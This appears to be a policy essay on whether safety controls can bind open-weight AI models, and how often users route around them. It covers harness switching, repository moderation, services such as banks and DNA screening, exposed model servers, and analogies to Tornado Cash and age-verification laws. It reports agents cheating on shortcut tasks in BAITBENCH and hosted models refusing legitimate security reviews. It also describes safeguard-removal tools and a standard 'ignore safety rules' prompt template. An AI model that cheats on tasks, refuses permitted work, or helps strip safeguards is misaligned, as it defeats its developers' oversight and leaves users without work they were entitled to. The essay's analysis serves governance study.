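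Harnesses differ much more in running cost. Vats and Golev found that one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved hard task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. A company with a large token bill therefore has a reason to try the free harnesses.

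Changing the harness does not seem to make models more honest either. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with shortcuts that let them cheat. When the researchers moved two models from their developers' harnesses to OpenCode, GPT-5.4's cheating rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% of matched runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant.

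These tests mostly cover programming and leave out much of what customers pay for, such as a pleasant interface, support, and connections to a company's calendar and documents. Those features can make a harness valuable without making the model more capable. They may keep an ordinary business loyal, but they are of little use to a hacker.

### A large supply of free harnesses

Good free alternatives are easy to find. Codex and OpenCode are open source, and mini-SWE-agent is only about a hundred lines long. A competent programmer could write something similar in a day, and a coding agent could write it in minutes. Even if every harness maker agreed to follow a safety rule, it would not bind someone who wrote their own harness.

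Harnesses also work with models from many developers. In *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, Raschka ran open-weight models on a personal computer with Alibaba's Qwen-Code, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Andrew Ng's team moved to the free harness OpenWorker after two closed models refused to do a security review.

Closed labs can more easily make the parts of a system work together. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* points out that they can design everything from the software on their chips to the screen the customer uses, while an open-weight model has to work in settings its developer doesn't control. Z.ai now offers its own harness for GLM-5.3, called ZCode, and advertises that the model scores 2.4 points higher in it than in Claude Code. Even if that figure is right, few people would choose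 a harness that enforces a rule they don't want for so small a gain.

### Training a model for one harness

A lab might make its harness harder to replace by training the model in it, so that the model learns the harness's tools and conventions and works badly elsewhere. This has happened by accident with small open-weight models. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested several models that other researchers had trained on records of agents at work. Many of the records came from a single harness, OpenHands. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that two of these models solved, with the original models for comparison.

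| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, trained from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model lost 29 points when it moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego almost stopped working in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format OpenCode could not parse. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the training caused the dependence, since the original models' scores varied by fewer percentage points between harnesses. But the original Qwen3-32B also lost nearly three-quarters of its score in mini-SWE-agent, a larger proportional drop than the Nebius model's. In most cases the trained models still did better than the originals in an unfamiliar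 harness, so the training harmed them less than the 29-point drop suggests.

The largest models show little sign of this dependence. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 score about the same in several harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three. Large models have probably learned from such varied material that they have little trouble with a new set of tools.

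Even if a lab tied an open-weight model to its harness, people with the weights could train the model to use another. Thangarajah and colleagues improved a model's performance in several unfamiliar harnesses by training it on records of just 576 successfully completed tasks. Someone could do this once and publish the result for everyone. A lab that keeps its weights closed could make such a tie last longer, but it can already enforce its rules on its own servers.

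### What Google could require of Android phones

Google has set rules for devices that run free software. Anyone can copy and change the basic code of Android, its phone operating system. But Google's app store, Maps and the background services that many apps depend on are not part of that code, and a phone maker needs Google's permission to include them.

Interconnects quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who argued in 2011 that Google gave Android away because it wanted to make every layer between itself and the consumer free, so that nobody could cut it off from the people who used its search engine. Android complemented Google's search business in the way that model weights complement hosting.

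In return for the app store, Google required phones to pass its compatibility tests and makers to install its search app and Chrome browser. Makers also had to promise not to sell any phones that ran a version of Android Google had not approved. In 2018, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for these and related practices. A court upheld most of the decision in 2022 but reduced the fine slightly.

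Google has also used this power for safety. In August 2025 it announced that approved phones would block apps from developers who had not verified their identity, including apps from outside its store. The rule was to start in four countries in September 2026. After complaints, Google promised a way for experienced users to install such apps anyway. Google could plan such a rule for free software because few phone makers outside China can do without its approval.

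In 2011 Amazon began selling Fire tablets with its own version of Android and its own app store instead of Google's. They did reasonably well as cheap devices for reading and watching films, but the Fire Phone of 2014 failed. It lacked Google's apps and had far fewer apps overall, though it was also expensive and sold mainly through one American network. Amazon wrote off $170 million and stopped selling the phone the next year.

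After the US government restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, the company's new phones could not include Google's services. Huawei built its own app store and services, but its phone sales outside China collapsed. In China, where phones already did without Google's store, it lost much less at first. Later restrictions on chips hurt it everywhere, so the loss of Google's services explains only part of its decline. Still, because the Android code was the same in both markets, the difference between them suggests that Google's power came from the services people wanted on their phones.

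A harness maker would need something as hard to replace as Google's store. Anthropic has Claude, and could require people who want its most capable models to use an approved harness. Nobody has an equivalent for an open-weight model. Interconnects notes strong demand for the coding subscriptions that Moonshot and Z.ai sell, even though anyone can download their models, because most people would rather buy a cheap interface with the computing included. But the computing is the valuable part of that bundle, and other hosts sell it too.

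The outside services that agents need, such as email, payments and code repositories, may be the closest equivalent to Google's store. Many banking apps won't run on phones that fail Google's security checks, and a bank could similarly refuse agents whose harness it didn't trust. However, an ordinary computer gives the bank much weaker proof of which software is running than an approved phone does.

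## Can model repositories and the services agents call enforce safety rules?

Someone who runs both the model and the harness on their own machines still has to download the weights from somewhere, and their agent may need outside services, such as a bank or a laboratory supplier. Both the repository that hosts the weights and these services could enforce safety rules. Unlike money held by a bank, however, the files a repository distributes can be copied by anyone.

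### What Hugging Face can do about a model

Hugging Face is the main public repository for open-weight models. It hosts more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Its staff can see a model's files, its description and the account that uploaded it, but not what people do with the model after they download it.

Hugging Face's content policy bans anything designed to damage computers, gain unauthorized access to them or generate malicious code, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. It also bans sexual content made without consent and any sexual content involving minors. Before uploading a model, users must take steps to reduce the risk that it could produce child abuse material or material that promotes terrorism. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content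 Policy* dates the policy to April 2025 and had recorded no changes by October 2026.

Enforcement relies largely on reports from users. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion about it. According to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, after reviewing a report, staff can ask the uploader for changes, make the model harder to find, label it as unsuitable for some audiences, remove it or close the uploader's account.

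An uploader can also require people to request access to a model. But Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a default setting that admits everyone who shares their personal information. The uploader can instead review each request by hand, which helps a lab that wants to share an early model with a few researchers, though someone who publishes a model for hackers has no reason to turn anyone away.

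Hugging Face does more to protect the people who download models. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, notes that a security company scans the files for malicious code and that users can see the results before downloading. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an independent researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on 26 November 2026 and found five that hid a program for taking over Windows computers. People had downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and one copy was still available from another registry.

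The scanner doesn't catch everything. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a malicious upload that drew no warning, though Hugging Face disabled it and twelve related repositories the same day. The company has good reason to respond quickly, because people would stop using a repository that infected their computers.

### Models without their safeguards

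Hugging Face has been slower to act on models that endanger someone other than the person downloading them. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models in July that were tagged as having had their safeguards removed, about 0.2% of everything on the site.

In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. In November, the same uploader still had other models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. Anyone could download that version after accepting some conditions. A different uploader's version came with the claim that its makers had tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

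The policy's wording allows this. A model without refusals will help with an attack, but it will also answer a nurse's question about overdoses, so its maker can deny having designed it for attacks. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine". That defense is reasonable for many of the 6,500 models. It is much weaker for a model whose description offers it for offensive hacking, and enforcing a rule against such models would not require judging hidden intentions.

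Models without safeguards are fairly easy to find, because uploaders want people to find them. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May and colleagues at the security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for telltale words and used an AI model to sort the 17,727 results. About 30% were false alarms. If Hugging Face removed every model that advertised a lack of safeguards, uploaders would presumably use vaguer descriptions, but that would also make the models harder for ordinary users to find. Hugging Face could also test suspicious models on a few dozen harmful requests. This would cost little for small models, and 41% of the models in the study had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

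### What removal achieves when copies exist

Garcia and colleagues found 3,471 original models without safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that need less memory, an average of 2.4 copies per original. They conclude that removing an original does little to reduce supply because other accounts have already republished it.

The number of copies varies widely between models. One producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while the rest averaged fewer than two. Some models may have no copies, and removing those models would make them much harder to get. All 8,164 copies were on Hugging Face when Garcia and colleagues counted them, so the company could have removed them along with the originals.

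Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. Hugging Face has since removed one of those accounts, which had made 936 copies. Closing all three would disrupt supply far more than pursuing the producers, 61% of whom had published only one such model. But one of the three had converted more than 26,000 models, and only 6% of those lacked safeguards, so closing that account would mostly hurt people with ordinary uses. Removing individual files would be fairer to them but slower.

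Safety rules are harder to enforce on copies outside Hugging Face. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications built on models without safeguards. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned the same outside registry, and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The registry makes a model easy to install, and new applications became more common as it matured, several months before the number of new models surged. A rule that applied only to Hugging Face would therefore miss a good part of the supply. An AI model used in the study classified 25% of the applications as plainly malicious, but no person checked its classifications.

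Removal has already been tested on a large scale with image models. Civitai, a repository for image models, tightened its rules in April 2025 and banned models of real people later that spring. *Monet* (2026) finds that many models built for harmful services moved to a less moderated site right after the April change. Users also uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. These models broke Hugging Face's own rules, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

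Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a forum where people request fake nude images. Its members had shared links to 1,451 sexual models, nearly all through one archive site that keeps models other repositories have removed. Of the models shared there, 63.0% had disappeared from their original repository at least once but remained available. Cui and colleagues conclude that repositories should focus on stopping harmful models before they are published.

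That is good advice, but the 63% figure doesn't measure how often removal fails. The study counted links that still worked, mostly on a site that preserves removed models, so it could not count models that vanished completely. It does show that people who want these models can still get many of them.

Large language models may be harder to preserve than image models because their files are much bigger. If sending data costs one cent per gigabyte, an archive would pay about $16 for each full download of Kimi K3 (1.56 TB), or $156,000 for 10,000 downloads. A volunteer running an archive probably couldn't afford that, though Hugging Face can. But a criminal group needs only one copy and would be willing to pay $16 for it.

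People can also remove the safeguards from the original GLM-5.3 at home, and Stokel-Walker notes that the modified model complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can do this work themselves, but that offering the finished product to everyone is a different matter. The work is getting easier, though. Producers published about 89 new models without safeguards per month before a tool automated the process in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterwards, according to Garcia and colleagues.

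*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes the best case for removal anyway, arguing that a US ban could reach repositories and cloud companies, and that driving dangerous models underground would make them unattractive to ordinary companies and users. This is probably right about ordinary users, who would rarely search an obscure site for a model. Removal would do less to stop an attacker, because finding another copy is a small part of the work an attack requires.

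### What Nvidia's purchase changes

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that Nvidia still expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

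Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that Hugging Face will stay open to models "from every model builder" and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it. He also expects Nvidia's engineers to help improve safety and model testing. The announcement doesn't mention the content policy, removals or models without safeguards.

Nvidia earns money when people run models, so it has a reason to keep the catalog large. But models without safeguards are a tiny part of it, so removing them would hardly affect chip sales. Nvidia could also afford many more moderators than Hugging Face can, and a scandal might hurt it more. Nvidia would face a harder choice if testers found a popular model like GLM-5.3 itself too dangerous to distribute. Refusing that model would conflict with the promise to support every model builder and would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips somewhat.

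### Registries of add-ons for agents

Agents can also download add-ons. Some connect an agent to an outside service such as email. Others, often called skills, are folders of written instructions that sometimes include code. A malicious add-on can do serious damage because the agent may already have access to its owner's files and passwords.

Registries check add-ons in different ways. The official registry for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, opened in September 2025. It confirms that publishers control the name they publish under and leaves most code scanning to the sites that host the code. The name check makes impersonation harder but doesn't show that an add-on is safe.

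ClawHub, the registry for a free agent called OpenClaw, started with even fewer checks. Anyone with a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish there. In February 2026 the security company Koi reported that it had examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. Of these, 335 came from a single campaign that tried to trick users into installing password-stealing software.

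OpenClaw responded within days by letting users report skills and automatically hiding any that drew more than three reports. It then arranged for VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, to check every skill. ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones, and VirusTotal rescans them all daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that a scanner may miss a skill that does its damage through ordinary written instructions. Another security company, Snyk, found 76 malicious skills across ClawHub and a second registry that month, and eight were still online when it published its results.

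These checks again protect the person who installs the add-on. A skill that helps an agent search other people's networks for weaknesses is not malware, and security testers have good uses for it. If a registry refused to list it, its author could share the folder directly, or a user could ask an agent to write a new one.

### Services that nobody can copy

A copy of a model's weights does everything the original does, but a copy of a bank's software doesn't contain anyone's money, and a copy of an online shop's software can't ship the shop's goods. Some services also have legal authority that a copy would lack, such as a license to take deposits or the power to register companies.

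| Layer | What it can see | What it can refuse | What a refused user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Files, description and uploader | A model or an account | Find another copy |
| Add-on registry | Code, instructions and publisher | An add-on | Install a copy or write a new one |
| Payment company | Buyer, seller, amount and past payments | A payment or an account | Pay another way, if the seller accepts it |
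| Website with accounts | The account and what the visitor does there | Entry or a single action | Use another site, if it offers the same thing |
| DNA synthesis company | The DNA sequence and the customer | An order | Try another company or buy a machine |

The services that agents call can apply rules without knowing which model an agent uses or where it runs. A bank can refuse a transfer even if the agent requesting it runs on a private computer with every safeguard removed. Anyone using the agent to steal money would then have to meet the bank's requirements or target someone else.

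Companies that rent out chips can likewise close the account of someone who self-hosts a model, but they have no control over users who run models on their own chips.

Payment companies can also influence what a repository hosts. Civitai banned models of real people because of their pressure, according to 404 Media. It needed these companies to accept credit cards, an ability it couldn't get by copying software. But the payment companies couldn't stop users from moving the files elsewhere, because downloading a free file requires no payment.

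### How a shop can identify an agent

Many websites already try to keep out unwanted automated visitors, mostly by guessing from their behavior. Shopping agents make this harder, because a shop may welcome an agent that wants to buy shoes and still want to block one that is testing stolen cards. In October 2025 Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with the internet company Cloudflare. It lets an agent prove who operates it:

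1. The company that runs the agent applies to Visa. If Visa approves it, the company publishes a public key, a long number that others can use to check its digital signatures. It keeps the matching private key secret.
2. When the agent visits a shop, it uses the private key to sign its request. The signature covers the address of the page and the time, so nobody can use it on a different site or much later.
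3. The shop, or a security company working for it, checks the signature against the public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from the approved company and that nobody altered it on the way.
4. The shop decides whether to let the agent in. The agent can also pass on details that help the shop recognize the customer.
5. At checkout, the payment goes to the bank that issued the customer's card. The bank looks at the account, the amount and the customer's usual spending, and may ask the customer to confirm the purchase before approving it.

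The signature identifies the company behind the agent but doesn't show what the person using it intends. It helps safety mainly because a shop can complain to that company, and Visa can withdraw approval if the complaints continue. An agent that someone builds themselves has no approved key, so a shop can block it, limit it to browsing or ask a person to take over.

A shop has to choose to do this, and few sites are good at recognizing automated visitors. Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, so it could spread signature checks quickly. But DataDome, which sells protection against bots, sent simple test bots to nearly 17,000 popular websites in 2025 and found that only 2.8% blocked all of them, down from 8.4% a year earlier. DataDome profits from bad results, and many of those sites may have little worth protecting. Even so, an unidentified agent can currently access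 most websites.

Banks do much better at the final step. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reported in 2025 that its members had stopped £1.45 billion of attempted unauthorized fraud the year before, about two-thirds of the total, while £722 million got through. They did this without knowing whether a person or an agent made each attempt. Banks can also sometimes reverse a payment afterwards.

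### How a DNA company checks an order

Companies that make DNA to order supply laboratories with genes for research and medicine. Someone could also order genes for a dangerous virus or toxin. A model running at home might help that person design a sequence, but a laboratory still has to make the DNA.

A company that screens orders first checks who the customer is and whether they work for a real institution. Software then compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a close match, a staff biologist reviews the order and may ask what the work is for and whether the institution's safety officers have approved it. The company then ships or refuses the order, and reports serious concerns to the authorities. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to follow a process like this and to keep records for at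 least eight years.

The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity to make genes. That figure is a fair guide to the share of honest laboratories' orders that companies screen, because these laboratories choose suppliers by price and speed. Screening may stop a smaller share of dangerous orders, since anyone who expects a refusal can choose a company outside the consortium.

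Researchers led by Microsoft tested screening programs on more than 70,000 computer-designed variants of harmful proteins, in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. The programs missed many at first, but after updates they caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers never made these proteins, so nobody knows how many of the 3% that were missed would have been dangerous.

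A test of whole companies went much worse. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, even though the researchers had deliberately made their orders suspicious. The two results are compatible because the earlier test measured software in ideal conditions, while this one measured what companies actually did. This test is therefore the better guide to the protection that existed then, and it suggests that most of the available improvement would come from getting companies to screen carefully.

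DNA companies can nonetheless see more than a host can, because they can examine the exact sequence they are about to ship, while a host has to judge a conversation that the user wrote. They still need to check the customer, since vaccine researchers have good reasons to order some dangerous sequences. They can also take a few days to decide, because a laboratory can wait for a gene much more easily than an agent can wait for its next command.

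This enforcement point could weaken as laboratories buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site. But only a few manufacturers make these machines, and they could build in screening and check who buys them. The machines also need chemical supplies, so a manufacturer might be able to refuse to supply a customer even after the sale.

### Harms that never reach such a service

Much harm requires no money, account or physical material from anyone else. Someone with a small model can write threats, invent evidence for a false rumor or search stolen private messages for embarrassing secrets. In Cui and colleagues' study, 55.8% of the fake sexual images and videos showed people who were not celebrities. Their makers could use free models on their own computers and post the results anonymously on a forum. The forum could delete a post, but no bank or shop was involved in making the images and videos.

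Hacking also falls partly outside these controls. An attacker can find a flaw and write code to exploit it without contacting anyone. The victim's permissions may stop the attack when it reaches their computer, but exploits work by bypassing the computer's usual checks, so the reliable defense is to repair the flaw.

The attacker may need an outside service afterwards to turn access into money. A bank can block a fraudulent transfer, but extortionists usually demand cryptocurrency, which victims can send without a bank approving the final payment. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that ransomware victims paid about $814 million in 2024, down 35% from the year before. Criminals who want to spend that money in shops often have to convert it through an exchange that checks identities, which gives investigators another chance to catch them. Spies who only want to read the victim's files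 don't need an exchange, so these checks don't affect them.

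## Who routes around such controls, and how often?

Every control described so far leaves some users a way around it, so its value depends on how many take it. The switching-cost model used invented numbers for this, and nobody seems to have published real ones for AI. A service that refuses a customer can't see where the customer goes next, and someone who runs a model at home has no reason to tell anyone. The existing AI evidence covers related questions, such as how many people run their own models and how readily paying customers switch models. Research on two rules outside AI comes closer to measuring how many people get around a control.

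### Model servers open to the internet

Many self-hosters use Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. By default, only programs on the same computer can use the model, but an owner can open it to the whole internet, on purpose or by accident. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, counts the servers that owners have left open. SentinelLABS, a security company's research group, worked with Censys, which scans the internet for connected devices. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 different servers in 130 countries. They learned from each server which models it held and what those models could do.

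Most of these servers were online only intermittently. The scans found 36% of them only once, while the 13% found more than a hundred times, about 23,000 servers, accounted for 76% of all sightings.

Over 48% of the servers listed tool calling as an ability. SentinelLABS considers open servers with tools the most serious risk it found, because an outsider might get the model to act on the owner's files or accounts. But the label mainly describes the model and doesn't prove that the owner has connected it to any real tools.

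At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard set of instructions that tell a model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, because the scans could find only instructions that were exposed and followed a recognizable template. Thousands of models on Hugging Face have already had their refusals trained away, so they can be used without such instructions.

None of these figures measures misuse. Running a model is legal, and most owners presumably use theirs for ordinary work. The scans counted internet addresses, and a home connection's address can change, so one computer may appear several times. They also missed every server kept private. Criminals have good reason to keep theirs private, so the scans probably found careless owners more often than dangerous ones.

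The models were also mostly too small to attack a company's network. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the three most common families were older versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

The study shows that a great deal of AI use is beyond the reach of any rule for hosts. About 32% of the servers ran on the largest clouds, whose operators can shut down a customer's machine. Another 32% were on telecom and home networks, where often nobody can do that, and SentinelLABS could not classify 16%.

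Open servers may also make it cheaper for other people to avoid a host's rules. A stranger who finds one may be able to use it without an account or payment, while the owner pays for the electricity. That would suit someone who sends spam in bulk. The scans measured how many servers were exposed to this kind of use, but not how often it happens.

### Honest users who left

The best-documented cases of people switching models after a refusal involve defenders. In one, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the break-in of July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team wanted a model to work through a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The team first tried closed models through commercial services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the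 services' filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days, without sending the stolen passwords in the log outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before they need it, but stresses that it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

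Andrew Ng's team had a similar experience when it asked for a security review of its own software. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol mapped possible attacks and then refused to continue, and that Claude Code with Fable 5 also refused. One of the two offered to continue only with a less capable model. The team completed the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in OpenWorker.

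Both organizations could switch more easily than most. Hugging Face already works with open models, and Ng's team was reviewing OpenWorker itself, which Ng had recently released and had an interest in promoting. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, a post for the security company Cisco Talos, that changing models delayed Hugging Face's investigation and that most companies lack the expertise to switch at short notice. Ng reports hearing from a number of frustrated security officers, but nobody has counted how many of them switched.

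These cases still bear out one prediction of the switching-cost model, that controls drive away honest users whose work is worth more than the trouble of switching. They also suggest that switching gets easier after the first time. A company that follows Hugging Face's advice and sets up an alternative in advance can avoid the next refusal with almost no effort, and so can a criminal group that has an alternative in place.

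Many companies already have another model they can use. *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, by the nonprofit OpenMined, cites a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers in which 37% said their companies used five or more models. Some systems automatically choose a model for each request and try another if the first answer is inadequate. OpenMined warns that a user of such a system can avoid safety controls by picking its least restricted model.

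The nonprofit OpenMined also proposes a way to keep honest users, such as these investigators, on services with safeguards. A service could accept technical proof that a log came from Hugging Face's own servers and that an authorized team was studying it, and then make a narrow exception to its filters. OpenMined has a stake in the idea because it is developing technology for this, but the proposal addresses the problem, which was that the service couldn't check who was asking or why.

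### Customers who stay

Most customers never get a refusal that matters to them, and until recently they showed little interest in leaving closed models. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) summarizes a study Nagle did with Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, using data from OpenRouter. Closed models had about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, although they cost six times as much on average. Open models usually performed at least 90% as well on common tests. Developers often stayed with a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and better.

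Nagle suggests several reasons. Teams have built their work around how one model behaves, trust familiar companies, and may not know about the newest alternatives. Closed developers can also offer contractual assurances, and some buyers worry about using Chinese models. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could save $24.8 billion a year by choosing on price and performance alone. That probably overstates the waste, because test scores leave out things customers reasonably pay for, such as reliability and someone to hold responsible. Nagle also advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

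Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found similar loyalty to a single model among companies. In any given month, at least half of the firms in their data used only one model. Most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to one model, which suggests that they were trying out alternatives without relying on them.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated that when one host raised its price by 10% for a model that other hosts sell too, it lost only a little more than 10% of its traffic in the short run. In the earlier example with many identical hosts, a host that charged 10% more to pay for screening lost all its customers. Real hosts seem able to charge that much more and keep most of their traffic, at least for a while. Demirer and colleagues caution that they could not fully separate the effect of price from other influences.

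A year later, in late November 2026, open-weight models had come to handle most of OpenRouter's tokens, but closed models still received most of the spending. The inertia that Nagle described has therefore lasted much better for expensive work than for bulk work.

Some of this change may have happened without anyone switching. Spending on OpenRouter grew quickly in 2026, and if most of the new work went to cheap models, their share would have risen even if no existing customer had switched. But some customers clearly did switch, as Vercel saw among the larger teams on its gateway. OpenMined names Airbnb and the investment firm Bridgewater among the organizations that have begun evaluating or adopting Chinese models.

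The inertia of Nagle's customers is a poor guide to what users do after a refusal. Those customers already had a model that did their work, and a cheaper one would only have saved them money. A user who has been refused has nothing to lose by trying another service, at least for that task. Inertia probably limits misuse earlier, because many people with a passing bad idea try it on the service they already use and never look for a less restricted one.

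### Sanctions on code that nobody could withdraw

The US government faced a problem much like controlling published weights when it tried to stop criminals from using Tornado Cash. The program runs on Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see every payment. Users deposit a fixed amount of cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address. If 1,000 people have each made one deposit, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing who made a given withdrawal. The Treasury said criminals had used the program to launder more than $7 billion since 2019.

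The developers had made the code impossible to change, so neither they nor the government could remove it. On 8 August 2022, the Treasury instead prohibited Americans from dealing with it. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, compared use before and after that date, with data up to December 2023.

Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of about 72%, and use stayed low. The code still worked, but its main websites had gone offline and some cryptocurrency exchanges had begun to block payments connected to it. Brownworth and colleagues think this blocking probably contributed to the decline.

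Those who remained could still get some privacy. After an initial rush of withdrawals, the pools for small and medium deposits eventually held more money than they had before it. Only the pool for the largest deposits, which held most of the money, did not fully recover.

The companies that process Ethereum transactions cooperated much less than the exchanges did. Firms called builders choose which transactions go into each block of the public record, and 12 of them assembled about 79% of the blocks in the study. The share of blocks that included Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions. A transaction needs only one willing builder, and earlier research cited in the report found that refusals by other builders delayed transactions by seconds.

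Some large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions in August 2023, when a court ruled that the sanctions were lawful. After that, two builders produced more than half of the blocks containing these transactions. Such blocks earned lower fees on average, so the remaining builders do not seem to have included the transactions for the money. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the system's resistance to censorship was more fragile than its designers intended.

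The 72% figure measures the fall in use of one tool, not a fall in money laundering. The study did not follow departing users to other services. It could not distinguish criminals from people who wanted privacy for innocent reasons, or Americans from foreigners to whom the ban mostly didn't apply. It also had no comparison group for total use, so other changes in the cryptocurrency market may account for part of the decline.

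In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by imposing the sanctions. The court reasoned that nobody owned or controlled the unchangeable code, so it was not property that the government could block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A file of published weights differs legally from a running program in several ways, but a government that tried to sanction the file itself could expect to face a similar argument.

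### Age checks on pornography sites

Laws on pornography sites offer better evidence about where people go. Louisiana began requiring these sites to verify visitors' ages in January 2023, and 24 other US states have passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in nearly all of those states. Its two biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws, so people could use those sites instead. They could also reach Pornhub through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else.

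*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) used Google search data to compare states that had passed an age-verification law with a combination of states that had not, weighted to match earlier search patterns. Three months after a law passed, searches for the largest complying site were 51% lower than expected, while searches for the largest non-complying site were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher.

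These percentages show the direction of the change but cannot be added together, because each has a different starting point and searches are not the same as visits. Google also estimates location from a user's internet address, so someone using a VPN may not be counted in their own state's figures.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems. They used records from about 550,000 American internet users who had agreed to let the research company Comscore track their browsing. Comscore knew where each device belonged even when its user had a VPN on. For each state where Pornhub blocked access, Brown and colleagues compared the time people spent on pornography sites before and after the block with the time spent by people in states that had no block yet.

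| What happened to every 100 hours on the 25 largest sites | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never applied the law | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, mainly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to others | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

The restrictions affected 50 of the 100 hours, and 40 of those 50 continued by another path, a displacement rate of about 80%. Time on Pornhub itself fell by 54%, so anyone who looked only at Pornhub's traffic would have greatly overestimated the laws' effect. When a host reports how much misuse it has stopped on its own service, readers may overestimate the effect of its controls in the same way.

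The study has important limits. Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time people in blocked states still spent on restricted sites, but some of that time may have been spent looking at a notice about the block. They followed each state for only about two months after its block. The records exclude private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most visits to these sites come from phones.

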